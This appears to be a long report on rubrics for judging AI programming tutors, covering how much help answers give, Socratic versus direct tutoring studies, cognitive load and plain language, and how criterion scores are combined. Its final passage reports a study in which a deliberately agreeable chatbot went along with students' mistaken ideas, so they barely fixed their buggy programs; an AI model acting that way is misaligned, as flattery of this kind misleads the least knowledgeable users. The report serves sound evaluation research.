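In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven reviewed experiments with tutoring software and called the problem of deciding how much help to give the "assistance dilemma". McLaren's *The Assistance Dilemma And Discovery Learning* quotes the question as how learning environments should "balance assistance giving and withholding". Help lets a stuck student continue, but it may also remove the effort from which the student would have learned. If the tutor withholds help, the student may make that effort or may spend the evening on a misplaced bracket and learn nothing, and the tutor has to choose before knowing which will happen.

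Advocates of direct instruction and discovery learning have long argued over how much help to give students. According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, Koedinger and Aleven did not expect either side to win. They wanted researchers to determine how much help produces the most learning for a given teaching goal and state of student knowledge.

The same answer can be rated differently depending on the exercise's learning goal. Suppose an assistant gives a student the correct starting value for the inner loop in has_repeats. If this week's topic is nested loops, the assistant has given away what the student was supposed to work out. If the topic is reading data from a file, and has_repeats is just a small function the program needs, the student loses little and has more time for the real exercise.

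How much a hint helps also depends on what the student lacks. In *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices*, Xiao, Hou and Stamper (2024) watched 12 beginners use a tool that prepared four hints for every request. From least to most specific, these were a general pointer, a description of the next step, example code for a similar step, and the exact code for the next step. Students could press a button to get a more specific hint. One student, who had forgotten how to write a for loop, already knew what the description of the next step told her and moved straight on to the example code, which showed her the syntax. Two other students received the same general pointer. One went back to the problem description and found what he had misread, while the other read the pointer aloud and still couldn't find the error.

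General hints alone could be useless or even misleading, particularly for questions about syntax. Where experts had judged the hints appropriate, students made the right change in 59% of instances after reaching the example code, and in five more instances after seeing the exact code. The sample of twelve students is very small, but a rubric that always gave more marks for less help still seems unfair to the student who forgot the for loop.

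### Scoring how much an answer gives away

The simplest method is a yes-or-no question about whether the answer reveals the solution. Lee Solano and colleagues had experts judge this for each explanation of an error message, and separately judge whether the explanation helped too much. An answer can help too much without revealing the solution. Suppose a student writes, "I think my inner loop is wrong, but I can't see why." The assistant explains that the loop compares elements with themselves, lists the values of i and j on every pass, and stops short of giving the new starting value. It hasn't stated the fix, but it has done nearly all the work the student was about to do.

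The response "Ask your lab tutor" passes both tests. Yes-or-no questions like these therefore need to be paired with a question about whether the assistant's response helped the student make progress.

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a five-level scale that runs from no real help to a finished solution. (Lee, Park and colleagues are a different group from Lee Solano and colleagues.) The invented replies below all respond to the student who pasted in has_repeats and wrote, "It says True for every list. Why?"

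| Level | What the answer does | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0, minimal | Gives no substantive help with the task | I can't help with lab exercises. Please ask your tutor. |
| 1, prompting | Asks the student to think or try, without steering | What have you tried so far? Take a short list and work through your function on paper. |
| 2, hinting | Points to a relevant idea, function or place in the code, with no concrete solution | Look at the line that starts your inner loop. Which two positions does the function compare first? |
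| 3, explaining | Explains an approach that the student still has to apply | Any value equals itself, so a search for repeats must never compare an item with itself. Check each item only against the items that come after it. |
| 4, solving | Gives a complete solution to this task, ready to use | Change the inner loop to for j in range(i + 1, len(values)). |

The scale measures only how much help a reply gives, so a 4 is neither better nor worse than a 2. It also doesn't measure whether the help is correct. The "wrong cause" reply from the earlier example, which told the student to store the result and return it after both loops, would probably count as solving even though it doesn't fix the code.

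To score the level of help in an answer, an evaluator needs a target level to compare it with. Raters could read the exercise and the student's message and agree on how much help the student needs, such as a hint, before they read the assistant's answer. Too much help and too little are worth recording as separate errors because they need opposite fixes. The choice of target matters most when an answer must meet every criterion to count as good, because one sentence that gives too much help can then make an otherwise excellent answer fail.

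The line between explaining and solving is hard to draw for small bugs. The level 3 reply leaves the student only the short step of turning "the items that come after it" into i + 1, and a strict rater might say there is nothing left to solve. Lee and colleagues count a reply as solving if the student can apply it to the task as it stands, whether or not it contains code. By that standard, CodeHelp's response in the Auckland lab, which told a student in plain words to start the inner loop from i + 1, would be a 4.

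### An assistant with no teaching instructions

Lee and colleagues applied their scale to conversations from an introductory AI course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where 203 students used GPT-4o-mini for help with seven programming assignments. The model's only standing instruction was that it was a helpful assistant, with no guidance on how to teach.

Of the 14,637 responses, 55.2% solved the student's task, 40.3% explained an approach, 2.2% gave minimal help, and 2.0% prompted the student to think. Only 43 responses (0.3%) were hints.

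Some of this help was appropriate. Nearly a third of the students' messages were conceptual questions, about a Python library for instance, and an explanation is a good reply to those. The replies to other messages are more worrying for a teacher. When students asked the assistant to write something, about 80% of the responses were complete solutions, as were nearly two thirds when students supplied context, such as their code or an error message. Students who paste in an error message may want only to know what it means, but this assistant usually gave them a complete solution.

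The true share of solutions may be higher still. The researchers left out the final response of each of the 2,214 conversations because they also wanted to study what students did next. Those responses may include more solutions, since a student who has just received working code has a good reason to stop asking. A language model assigned the levels for the full set, and it tended to label solving as explaining. Two of the researchers had labelled 300 responses by hand, 175 of them as solutions. The model labelled 57 of those 175 as explaining and made the reverse mistake nine times. Applying those error rates to all the responses would raise the share of solutions to roughly 65%, but the correction is imprecise because the 300 were not a simple random sample.

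The two researchers agreed on 95% of the 300 responses. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.90, where 1 would be perfect. For the distinction between explaining and solving, it was 0.89. So people can make that distinction consistently, at least when they have written the definitions themselves.

After the researchers settled their disagreements, the sample held 175 solutions, 116 explanations, seven minimal responses, two hints and no prompts, even though they had oversampled the rare levels. The agreement of 0.90 is therefore very little evidence that raters can tell a hint from a prompt, or a generous hint from a brief explanation. Those are the distinctions that matter for an assistant with guardrails, whose designers have already told it not to solve the exercise. Anyone who uses the scale on CodeHelp or a Socratic tutor will have to measure agreement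 again.

The distribution describes behaviour but doesn't show harm. The average level of help students received added almost nothing to predictions of their exam scores.

### How scaffolding became "pedagogical value"

The meaning of scaffolding can change when it is turned into a rubric criterion. Wlodarski cites the Auckland theme as "not providing solutions", but his criterion for it, pedagogical value, does not measure whether an answer gives away the solution.

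The criterion even penalises assistants for holding back. The invented hint about the inner loop would probably get 1 out of 3, because level 1 covers superficial answers that lack the reasoning or examples a learner needs. The reply that solves the problem would get 3 if it included a brief explanation of why the change works and a list to try it on. Tuning an assistant to raise this score would push it towards telling students more.

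Structure and examples are part of scaffolding in the original sense, since a good example is a demonstration and a well-ordered explanation can draw attention to what matters. In Wlodarski's third session, students applied the design concepts to their own project with help from a tutor that had an exemplary design on file, but the rubric's scores would not show whether an answer had done too much of the designing for them.

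An evaluator can keep pedagogical value as a measure of how good an explanation is, and score the amount of help separately.

### Does withholding more help students learn?

The experiment by Eastwood and colleagues is a fairly clean test because its four assistants all ran on GPT-4o and differed only in their instructions and the information they received. The analysis included 132 of the 598 people enrolled in an introductory Python course at a large American university in autumn 2025, each randomly assigned to one assistant. The three tasks were those of the Auckland lab.

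| | Direct, with context | Direct, no context | Socratic, with context | Socratic, no context | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 37 | 32 | 30 | 33 | |
| Agreement that it helped them complete the tasks (1 to 5) | 4.27 | 4.16 | 3.53 | 4.12 | Yes |
| Messages per problem | 4.1 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 11.1 | Yes |
| Characters per message | 81 | 126 | 54 | 69 | Yes |
| Students who fully explained a bug afterwards | 67% | 61% | 48% | 50% | No |

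The test compares all four groups at once, so a significant result strictly shows only that the ratings differ somewhere by more than chance alone would usually produce. But three of the averages lie within 0.15 of each other, and the Socratic assistant with context is well below them. It is odd that having more information made the Socratic assistant less popular. Perhaps students find it more irritating to get another question from an assistant that can see their code, though that is a guess. Students wrote the longest messages to the direct assistant that couldn't see their work, presumably because they had to describe it first.

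Students rated the Socratic assistant with context as the most stressful, but the ratings for stress did not differ significantly, and neither did those for correct information or for help in understanding the problem. Twenty students used another chatbot during the study, including 7 of the 30 (23%) who had the Socratic assistant with context. The share in the other groups was 9% to 15%, and that difference wasn't significant either. Most of the 20 complained of inadequate guidance, four said that the assistant went round in circles, and one called it "super rigid".

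To measure comprehension, the researchers again showed students the faulty function for adding up the values around a cell in a grid. Straight after the assignment, students had to identify the error and explain their fix. With the groups combined by style, about 64% of students with direct assistants gave full explanations, compared with 49% of those with Socratic ones. With groups of this size, the 15-point gap could still be due to chance. The trial therefore provides no evidence that Socratic questions improved understanding, and only weak evidence that they harmed it. It also provides no evidence about what students remembered a month later.

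*To Tell or to Ask?* (Liding, Osmolovskiy and colleagues, 2026) examined longer-term effects in a randomised trial with 178 students over two semesters of an introductory course. The trial compared targeted hints with Socratic ones on the regular coding assignments. Students with Socratic hints spent more time, made more attempts, typed more and repeated more of their errors. The researchers found no evidence of a long-term gain to make up for this.

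In *Pacing for Mastery*, Tran, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave students in introductory courses a fast, medium or slow assistant. The slow assistant, which worked in a Socratic style, significantly increased learning, especially among students who knew less to begin with. The fast assistant helped more advanced students at first, but they retained so little that the advantage disappeared. The medium assistant, which used the kind of instructions instructors typically write, produced no significant improvement. Because the slow assistant differed from the others in pace as well as in asking questions, the slower pace may have contributed as much to the gain as withholding solutions did.

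The length of a study may also matter. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026), 66 students in a graduate robotics course used one of two tutors built on GPT-5 in three lab sessions over six weeks. The Socratic tutor replied with open questions throughout, while the other made students improve a vague or lazy prompt before it would answer. The Socratic group did worse on the programming tasks in the first session, by 0.8 standard deviations, but the gap was no longer significant by the second. A one-off experiment such as that of Eastwood and colleagues may therefore test Socratic tutors when they are least effective, while students are still getting used to them. Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation for the result of Liding and colleagues, whose students used the hints in their normal coursework.

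The two groups in the robotics course did not differ significantly in how much they learned in the first two sessions. In the third, the Socratic group gained 0.72 standard deviations more from the pre-lab test to the post-lab test. It had started 0.52 lower, so most of the extra gain was catching up, and it finished only about 0.2 ahead. Afterwards, 52 students used an unrestricted chatbot for a three-week project, and those who had worked with the Socratic tutor were more likely to ask it questions aimed at understanding. If that holds up elsewhere, the main benefit of an assistant that withholds solutions may be in how students use later assistants, which scores for individual answers would not measure.

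Together, these studies don't justify a criterion that rewards withholding solutions for its own sake. They measured different things over different periods, and the two that found learning gains compared the Socratic tutor with quite different alternatives. There is decent evidence that a tutor's questions slow students down and try their patience early on, but the evidence that students benefit in return is mixed.

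### Help that rises and falls

The Socratic assistants of Eastwood and colleagues and of Brender and colleagues had instructions to keep asking questions, whether or not the questions helped the student. Hou and colleagues built a tutor that gives more help when a student stays stuck. They divided each programming task into a few decisions, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. When a student is stuck on a decision, the tutor first names it and points to where the answer can be found. If that fails, it repeats the question with a specific hint, and if that fails too, it works through a smaller problem of the same kind. It supplies that one decision only if the student is still stuck, and then continues with the task. As soon as the student uses the help, the tutor returns to the lightest form of help.

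The researchers had 131 adults complete three Python tasks, one with this adjusting tutor, one with a tutor that answered everything and one with a tutor that only asked questions. All three tutors ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Participants put as much effort into working out their approach with the adjusting tutor as with the question-only tutor, and more than with the answering tutor. Their frustration, on a scale of 1 to 5, averaged 2.02 with the answering tutor, 2.44 with the adjusting tutor and 2.73 with the question-only tutor. But when they had to pick the most frustrating of the three, equal numbers chose the adjusting and question-only tutors. The study did not test learning, and the analysis covered only people who passed all three tasks.

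Hou and colleagues report that the adjusting tutor gave the full answer in 6% of sessions, the question-only tutor in 16% and the answering tutor in 60%. The 6% figure understates how often the adjusting tutor gave full answers, because the researchers did not count the same way for all three tutors. For the answering tutor, they counted every session with a complete program. For the other two, they counted only sessions in which a safety rule released the answer because the student had given up or had been stuck for too long. The adjusting tutor wrote complete programs in the chat about as often as the answering tutor did (0.89 times per session against 0.84), but it first went through the open decisions with the student.

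Whether code in a reply gives away the solution depends on what the student had already worked out. If a student has said that j should start just after i, an assistant that replies with `range(i + 1, len(values))` supplies only the Python syntax for the student's idea, but the same line gives away the whole solution to a student who has said only "it contains a bug". A rater who scored single replies would therefore see no difference between two tutors that hand over code equally often, even if only one of them gives away solutions.

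To score fading, raters also have to decide which student successes justify less help. A correct answer to the tutor's question is the obvious sign, but students often don't answer. Hou and colleagues examined 515 occasions on which the tutor reduced its help, and only 282 followed an answer. In most of the other cases the student had pasted in a plan or a program. The tutor later had to supply 29% of the open decisions when the student's message had addressed the point under discussion, and 40% when the message had been about something else, though the second figure rests on only 72 decisions. Long, thoughtful messages were no more reliable a sign than short ones. Two coders agreed on whether a message was to the point for 94% of a sample. Raters can make the same judgement if they see the tutor's previous turn and the student's reply as well as the answer they are scoring.

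## Plain language and cognitive load

An assistant can give the right amount of help and still be hard for the student to follow. The Auckland students asked for simple language, and later rubrics assess this in different ways. Lee Solano and colleagues used two yes-or-no questions. One asked whether the explanation was clear and concise, and the other whether a novice could follow it without knowing jargon or advanced material. Wlodarski combined all of this into a single criterion named after cognitive load, a concept from educational psychology. However, raters see only the text, so they can't directly observe the load a student experiences.

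### Where the load comes from

The psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s. It starts from the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is consciously thinking about. *Measuring the Cognitive Load of Learning to Program* (Zavgorodniaia, Duran and colleagues, 2020) summarises the theory for computing teachers. Working memory can hold only a handful of elements for a short time, while long-term memory is practically unlimited and stores knowledge in organised units called schemas. Someone who has learned a schema can treat it as a single element, however complicated it is.

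To see why has_repeats returns True for every list, a beginner has to keep track of i, j, the values at those two positions and where the inner loop starts, and work out how they affect one another. An experienced programmer treats all of this as one element, a function that compares every pair, and has plenty of attention left to notice that some of the pairs match a value with itself.

Cognitive load theory distinguishes intrinsic load from extraneous load. Intrinsic load is unavoidable and depends on what the exercise is meant to teach and what the learner already knows. Extraneous load is avoidable and comes from poor materials. If an assistant explains a loop in words the student has to look up, looking them up takes working memory that the student needs for the loop. The two kinds of load add together, and a student who has too much to hold in mind at once doesn't learn.

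In 1998 the theorists added a third kind, germane load, for the effort of learning itself, such as explaining a step to oneself. Teachers were supposed to keep the other two low to make room for it. Critics, including some leading figures in the field, objected that this made the theory impossible to refute, because a researcher could call a heavy load germane if students learned a lot and extraneous if they learned little. Since a reformulation in 2010, the term has meant the working memory that a learner devotes to the intrinsic load, not a separate source of load. Zavgorodniaia and colleagues find the newer version more convincing, but note that some computing education researchers still cite the old one, apparently unaware that it changed. A rater doesn't need to settle this dispute, because nobody can tell from an answer how hard a student will think about it.

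The redundancy effect matters for scoring answers. Material that repeats what the learner already has can make learning worse, because the learner must read it and work out that it adds nothing. In 1991, Paul Chandler and John Sweller showed that when a diagram made sense on its own, learners did better without text that described it again.

The other is the expertise reversal effect. Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and their colleagues found that inexperienced electrical trainees needed explanatory text with a wiring diagram, while more experienced trainees did better with the diagram alone because the text had become redundant for them. Similarly, a line-by-line explanation of a loop may help a beginner but hinder a more experienced student.

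### From the text to the student

A rater who marks down a long, repetitive answer is predicting that a typical student in the course would find it harder to take in than a more concise one. Experiments like Chandler and Sweller's give some general support for this. To judge whether an answer is "appropriate for the student's level" without guessing, the rater also has to know which terms the lectures have explained, which parts of the programming language have come up, and roughly how far the students have got.

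Even a well-informed prediction can fail when students' prior knowledge varies, because a single score for the average student can't be right for all of them. Most of Wlodarski's 29 students knew little about finance, but five had their own investments and two had worked in financial technology. They all ran the same prompts, and some complained that the answers were "too technical", while others found them too general because they already understood the topic.

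Raters are also experts, which makes them poor at noticing jargon. To someone who has programmed for twenty years, "index" and "iterate" are ordinary words. A recent graduate of the course, or a list of the terms it has covered, can help raters identify words that students may not know.

Students don't always read everything the rater reads. In the small study of graded hints by Xiao and colleagues, experts judged 98% of the hints comprehensible, including every worked example. Yet three of the 12 students overlooked the line that imported Python's csv module in an example. Another copied `gender = row[0]` but missed the clear comment above it, which warned that the code assumed gender was in the first column. It was in a different column, so the student's program read the wrong data.

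Intrinsic load, the difficulty of the material itself, causes a different problem. An explanation of two processes that have to wait for each other will be hard to follow even if it is well written. If a rater marks it down for that, the assistant loses points because the student asked a difficult question. The criterion should cover only difficulty that a better answer could have avoided, so "extraneous load" or "clarity" would be a better name for it.

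### Measuring load in learners

The simplest measure of cognitive load is a single question that the psychologist Fred Paas introduced in 1992. After a task, learners rate their mental effort on a nine-point scale. This takes a few seconds, but it doesn't show what caused the effort. A student may report high effort because the assistant's answer was muddled, or because it was clear and gave them something worth thinking about.

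Hou and colleagues measured students' effort with three tutors on a five-point scale. Average effort was 2.98 with the tutor that answered everything, 3.34 with the one that only asked questions, and 3.44 with the one that adjusted its help. The researchers took the higher effort as a sign that students were still doing the thinking, but calling it "higher load" in a rubric would make it sound like a fault.

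They also asked participants how complex the task was and how much they had to make sense of it. Average answers to both questions were nearly identical across the tutors, even though participants sent about 17 messages per task to the adjusting tutor and only five to the one that answered everything. This is weak evidence that the longer conversations were no burden, because neither question was about the tutor's writing, and a bus-fare calculator is equally complex however clear the advice about it is. Hou and colleagues did not try to measure extraneous load separately, because they doubt that self-report can distinguish it from intrinsic load.

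In *Measuring cognitive load in introductory CS*, Morrison, Dorn and Guzdial (2014) adapted a cognitive load questionnaire from statistics teaching for programming courses. Three of its ten statements concern intrinsic load, including whether the topics were very complex. Three concern extraneous load, including whether the explanations were "full of unclear language", and four concern germane load.

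Zavgorodniaia and colleagues tested this questionnaire on 175 adults with little or no programming experience after they watched a 24-minute video lesson on Python. The answers fell neatly into three groups that matched the three sets of statements. This shows that the questionnaire measures three distinct things, though they may not be the three kinds of load. The germane statements ask whether the lesson "really enhanced" the learner's understanding, which sounds a lot like asking whether they enjoyed it. In the original statistics version of the questionnaire, high scores on those statements did not go with better learning.

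An evaluator of AI answers would want to use the statements about extraneous load, but their averages were about 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 10, which left hardly any room to detect an improvement. Participants had watched versions of the video in which text, speech or both accompanied the examples. If the text repeated the speech, the redundancy effect would predict more load for the people who got both, but the questionnaire showed no significant difference. The effect may have been absent, or the questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough to detect it. Learners also had to summarise 24 minutes in one rating, although working memory changes from second to second.

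According to *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), six of 39 studies of AI assistants for developers used the NASA Task Load Index, a general workload questionnaire, with mixed results. One found that GitHub Copilot lowered perceived effort and mental demand for novice programmers. The index measures overall workload. For a study of code generation tools, *Toward Inclusive AI-Driven Development* (2025) preferred a questionnaire that measures the three kinds of cognitive load separately.

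Researchers can also measure load without relying on learners' own reports, by tracking pupil size, heart rate, skin conductance or electrical activity in the brain while someone works. These signals follow load as it changes, but the equipment can be expensive and distracting, and most signals can't distinguish one kind of load from another.

A cheaper way to measure cognitive load is to give the learner a second, very simple task and see how much worse they do on it. White, Rose and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 computer science students in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*. Each student read six short Java programs, three of them with Google's Gemini chatbot open on a second screen. A small motor on the student's shoulder or arm buzzed every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button as soon as they felt it. The more the reading occupied them, the slower they pressed.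 After each program they answered four questions about it without the chatbot.

| | With the chatbot, compared with without |
|---|---|
| Reaction time while reading | 12.7% slower |
| Reaction time during the questions, with the chatbot gone | 6.9% slower |
| Reaction time overall | 11.2% slower |
| Workload that students reported | No significant difference |
| Average quiz score out of 4 | 3.22, compared with 3.23 |

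The students were apparently working harder without noticing. The researchers had excluded the moments when students were typing, so typing doesn't explain the difference. Students got full marks on about half of the programs, so the quiz was too easy to show whether the extra work helped. White and colleagues acknowledge that higher load sometimes reflects deeper engagement.

For a rubric, the most relevant question is how much of this load came from the chatbot's writing. One student blamed "the excessive and incomprehensive writing by the ai" for making them miss important information. But writing prompts, switching between two screens, and checking the explanation against the code may also have added load. The study can't separate these causes because it only compared having a chatbot with not having one. To test whether a rubric score for clarity predicts load, a study would need to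 show students wordy and concise versions of the same answer while measuring their load with the buzzing motor.

### What lowered the scores in Wlodarski's course

Wlodarski's tutor averaged 82.78% for cognitive load, so its 60 answers lost 31 of 180 possible points. He describes four of the answers as very verbose. If those four scored 1 and the rest scored 2 or 3, then 23 answers lost one point each and 33 got full marks. Most of the lost points would then come from answers that were only a little wordy. In one of the four verbose cases, the student asked the tutor to rephrase its answer.

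He found three recurring faults, though he doesn't say how often each occurred. The first was repetition. The tutor would make the same point in an introduction, the body and a summary, or repeat itself within a section. This is a clear example of the redundancy effect, and an instruction to make the course content accessible had not prevented it.

Another fault in the tutor's answers was unexplained terms. The instructor had tried to prevent them with a list of banned words, which included object-oriented programming vocabulary and some advanced terms from Domain-Driven Design. He had to repeat the ban in the tutor's long prompt for it to work. He also forgot to ban advanced finance terms, and these appeared in the answers.

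The remaining fault was too many examples in one answer. This was partly the instructor's doing, because he had configured the tutor to supply an example, an analogy or a small case study, and it always did. Under his rubric, examples raise the score for pedagogical value, but too many lower the score for cognitive load. An instructor who wants high scores for both needs to tell the assistant how many examples to give.

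Wlodarski suggests one or two. He also suggests limiting answers to two short paragraphs, leaving out introductions and summaries, and having the tutor make each key point only once. He had used the list of banned words in the course, but the other suggestions came from looking back at what went wrong, so nobody has yet shown that they would raise the scores. A strict length limit could easily lower the score for pedagogical value.

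### Breaking plain language into parts

A score of 2 for cognitive load doesn't tell the instructor which of these faults to fix. An answer can be short and full of jargon, or written in everyday words and three times too long. Four narrower checks are easier to act on:

| Part | What the rater checks | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Does the answer explain every technical term that the course hasn't introduced? | A list of terms from the lectures so far |
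| Constructs | Does it rely on any feature of the language that the course hasn't taught? | The syllabus, week by week |
| Sentences | Can a student follow each sentence at the first reading? | Someone close to the students' level |
| Layout | Does the main point come early, and is code easy to tell from prose? | The answer as it appears on the student's screen |

Raters need to check terms and constructs separately because a response can pass one check and fail the other. "Put the values in a set and compare the sizes" contains no difficult words, but it is useless to a student who hasn't met sets. "Adjust the lower bound of the inner iteration" uses only loops, which the student knows, but the student may not recognise them from that wording. Raters also need to check layout on the screen students see, because a saved transcript often loses the formatting and a rater may blame the assistant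 for an unbroken block of text that no student saw.

Telling a model to write plainly helps, but doesn't always make its explanations suitable for novices. In their prompt, Lee Solano and colleagues asked twice for an answer without jargon, but the experts still failed 11 of GPT-4.1's 100 explanations on suitability for novices. That criterion covers both jargon and assumed knowledge, so the score alone doesn't show which caused the failures.

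It is tempting to leave the sentences to a readability formula. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, one of the best known, estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The readability formula can underrate the difficulty of programming jargon because it counts syllables, and many of the terms are short, such as hash, heap, cast, thread and null. For example, an assistant might write about has_repeats, "Hash each key in a set and test for a hit". This sentence has 11 words of one syllable each and gets a grade of 0.5, which is easier than the first year of school. The assistant might also write, "The function compares each value with itself, so it always finds a repetition". This has 13 words and 21 syllables and gets a grade of 8.5, but most beginners would probably prefer it.

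Readability scores are even less reliable for answers that contain code. `range(i + 1, len(values))` has no sensible syllable count. A program that calculates the score may take the dot in `values.append(4)` for the end of a sentence, or treat a ten-line function without a full stop as one long sentence. An evaluator can remove the code first, but the score then leaves out what may be the hardest part of the answer. Explaining a term also worsens the score, since the explanation usually makes the sentence longer. A readability score can still help to find answers with very long sentences, as long as a person then reads them.

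### Rewriting an answer

Here is an invented reply to the student who pasted in has_repeats and asked why it returns True for every list. The reply has all three faults that Wlodarski found.

> Let's look at why your function returns True for every list. Your function performs a brute-force pairwise comparison, an approach with quadratic time complexity, but the nested iteration fails to exclude the reflexive case. When the two indices coincide, the equality predicate is trivially satisfied, which triggers the early return. In other words, because the reflexive case is included, the function returns True. The same thing would happen with a list of names, a list of dates or a list of student numbers. To fix this, adjust the lower bound of the inner iteration so that the reflexive case is excluded. In summary, your function returns True because the nested iteration includes the reflexive case.

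Everything in it is correct. At 115 words it isn't even very long, but the student has to get through three statements of the same diagnosis to find one piece of advice. The first step is to cut whatever the student doesn't need:

> Your nested iteration fails to exclude the reflexive case. When the two indices coincide, the equality predicate is trivially satisfied, which triggers the early return. Adjust the lower bound of the inner iteration so that the reflexive case is excluded.

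The shortened reply has 40 words. It omits the introduction, the repetitions, the three near-identical examples and the remark about time complexity, all of which added extraneous load. The remark about time complexity is extraneous only because this exercise isn't about efficiency. In a lesson on efficiency, cutting it would make the reply easier by removing part of what the student has to learn.

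A beginner still can't read it. The second step replaces the jargon and starts from one concrete comparison:

> On the first pass, i and j are both 0, so your function compares the first value in the list with itself. The two always match, so the function returns True straight away. You can fix this by changing where the inner loop starts so that it never compares a value with itself.

Replacing the terms "reflexive case" and "equality predicate" reduces extraneous load again, because the student no longer has to translate them. The concrete comparison temporarily reduces intrinsic load, because the student follows a single pass with both positions at 0 instead of thinking about every combination of i and j at once. The full difficulty returns when the student has to choose a new starting point that works on every pass, which is the part of the exercise worth leaving to them. All three versions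 leave that choice open, so they give about the same amount of help.

The plain version has 48 words, eight more than the jargon-filled version before it, so a rater who judged only by brevity would prefer the jargon-filled one.

Suppose an instructor now asks for something shorter still, and the assistant drops the second sentence and the end of the last one:

> On the first pass, i and j are both 0, so your function compares the first value in the list with itself. You can fix this by changing where the inner loop starts.

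This reply is clear, and a rater might well give it full marks for cognitive load, but a student could reasonably conclude from it that the inner loop should start at 1, which fixes only the first pass. The shorter version omits "so that it never compares a value with itself", the only words that turned one bad comparison into a general rule, so the student has to work out that rule.

The hints that Xiao and colleagues tested had a similar limit. The two kinds written in ordinary language averaged about 30 words, and students often went on to the worked examples, which averaged 12 lines of code. The worked examples were longer but easier to use because students didn't have to reconstruct the missing code from memory.

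For a student in a later course, the best reply would probably be the six-word "You're comparing each value with itself", because the student already knows enough to fill in the rest.

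## Turning criterion scores into a verdict

When a teacher compares two assistants, one may be more accurate while the other reveals less of the solution. Evaluators usually use a formula to decide how much each quality counts. The choice of formula can matter as much as the scores. On the expert ratings that Lee Solano and colleagues collected, GPT-4.1 gets 84% under one common formula and 32% under another.

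### Five rubrics side by side

One of the simplest rubrics comes from *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (Phung, Pădurean and colleagues, 2023), an early study in which two experts judged one-sentence hints for faulty Python programs on four yes-or-no attributes. *Hints-In-Browser* (Kotalwar, Gotovos and Singla, 2024) used the same attributes for hints from small models that run inside a web browser.

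In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) took 192 mathematics dialogues that ended with a student's mistake or confusion, and collected the next reply from human tutors and seven models. Annotators rated each reply on eight dimensions, choosing one of three labels for each, such as "yes", "to some extent" or "no".

The rubric in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* is for feedback on a code-reading exercise, in which students explain in plain English what a few lines of code do. Three of the researchers scored 360 messages written by nine human teaching assistants and one model. They first tried four levels per criterion but couldn't reliably tell them apart, so they used three.

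| | Phung and colleagues | Maurya and colleagues | Lee Solano and colleagues | *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* | Wlodarski |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Yes/no | Three labels | Yes/no | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Truth | Correct | Part of guidance | Correctness, selectivity | Part of other criteria | Accuracy |
| Finding the problem | Part of correct | Mistake identification, mistake location | Completeness | Identification of issues | None |
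| Moving the student on | Informative | Guidance, actionability | Socratic | Guidance | Pedagogical value |
| Leaving work to do | Conceal | Revealing of the answer | No solution, no overhelp | Concealment | None |
| Ease of reading | Comprehensible | None | Clarity, novice appropriate | Part of conversationality | Cognitive load |
| Fit with the student's message | None | Coherence | Part of selectivity | None | Relevance |
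| Tone and manner | None | Tutor tone, human-likeness | None | Acknowledgement, conversationality | Supportiveness |
| Way of combining | All four required | Share with the desired label, per dimension | Share passing each criterion, and share passing all eight | Sum out of 10 | Mean as a percentage, per criterion |

All five rubrics have a criterion for helping the student make progress, and all but Wlodarski's have one for leaving the student some work. Correctness affects the score in all five, though two have no separate criterion for it. In the mathematics rubric, a tutor who says something false loses the mark for guidance, because guidance must be correct to count. In the code-reading study, a misleading suggestion scores 0 for guidance.

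A plain average also implicitly gives more weight to qualities that have more criteria. Lee Solano and colleagues have two criteria for withholding and one for completeness, so averaging their eight results gives withholding twice the weight of completeness.

### Should tone count?

The researchers disagree most about tone. Two of the five rubrics leave it out, and the other three define it differently. Wlodarski defines supportiveness as praise plus an invitation to explore. Maurya and colleagues label a reply encouraging, neutral or offensive, and treat only "encouraging" as desirable. The code-reading study scores conversationality. A message gets full marks, with or without praise, if it speaks to the student directly, in a few natural sentences, without lists or sign-offs. Experiments by Richard Mayer and colleagues support this criterion: students learned better from text that said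 "your lung" than from text that said "the lung".

Nearly every message in the code-reading study got full marks for conversationality, and the researchers suggest the criterion could be dropped. They had added it because small models sometimes wrote incoherent feedback or addressed the wrong person, which leading models rarely do.

In mathematics, by contrast, tone can decide who wins. Human experts had the desired tone in 92% of their replies and Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, in only 16%. None of the replies was offensive, so if "neutral" also counted as acceptable, every tutor would score 100%. Maurya and colleagues did not average their eight dimensions, but their figures make it easy to see what an average would do:

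| Tutor | Encouraging tone | Average of all eight | Average without tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92% | 79.0% | 77.1% |
| Sonnet | 55% | 76.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 16% | 76.2% | 84.7% |
| Mistral | 15% | 73.0% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 71.4% | 76.3% |

The human experts rank first when tone is included and fourth, behind three models from 2024, when it is left out. Maurya and colleagues call Llama-3.1-405B the most effective model, followed by Mistral, which matches the order in the last column. They seem to have given tone very little weight when interpreting their results.

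An agreeable assistant may also mislead the people who know least. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 undergraduates debugged two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used one chatbot that went along with their mistaken ideas and another that tended to correct them. Both ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same notes on what the student seemed to have misunderstood. With the corrective chatbot, students closed 49.3% of the gap between the faulty program's performance and that of a fully repaired one. With the agreeable chatbot, they closed 4.8%, which was not distinguishable from no improvement.

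Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) failed to notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and students' ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly between the chatbots. One student who had got lost with the agreeable chatbot said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

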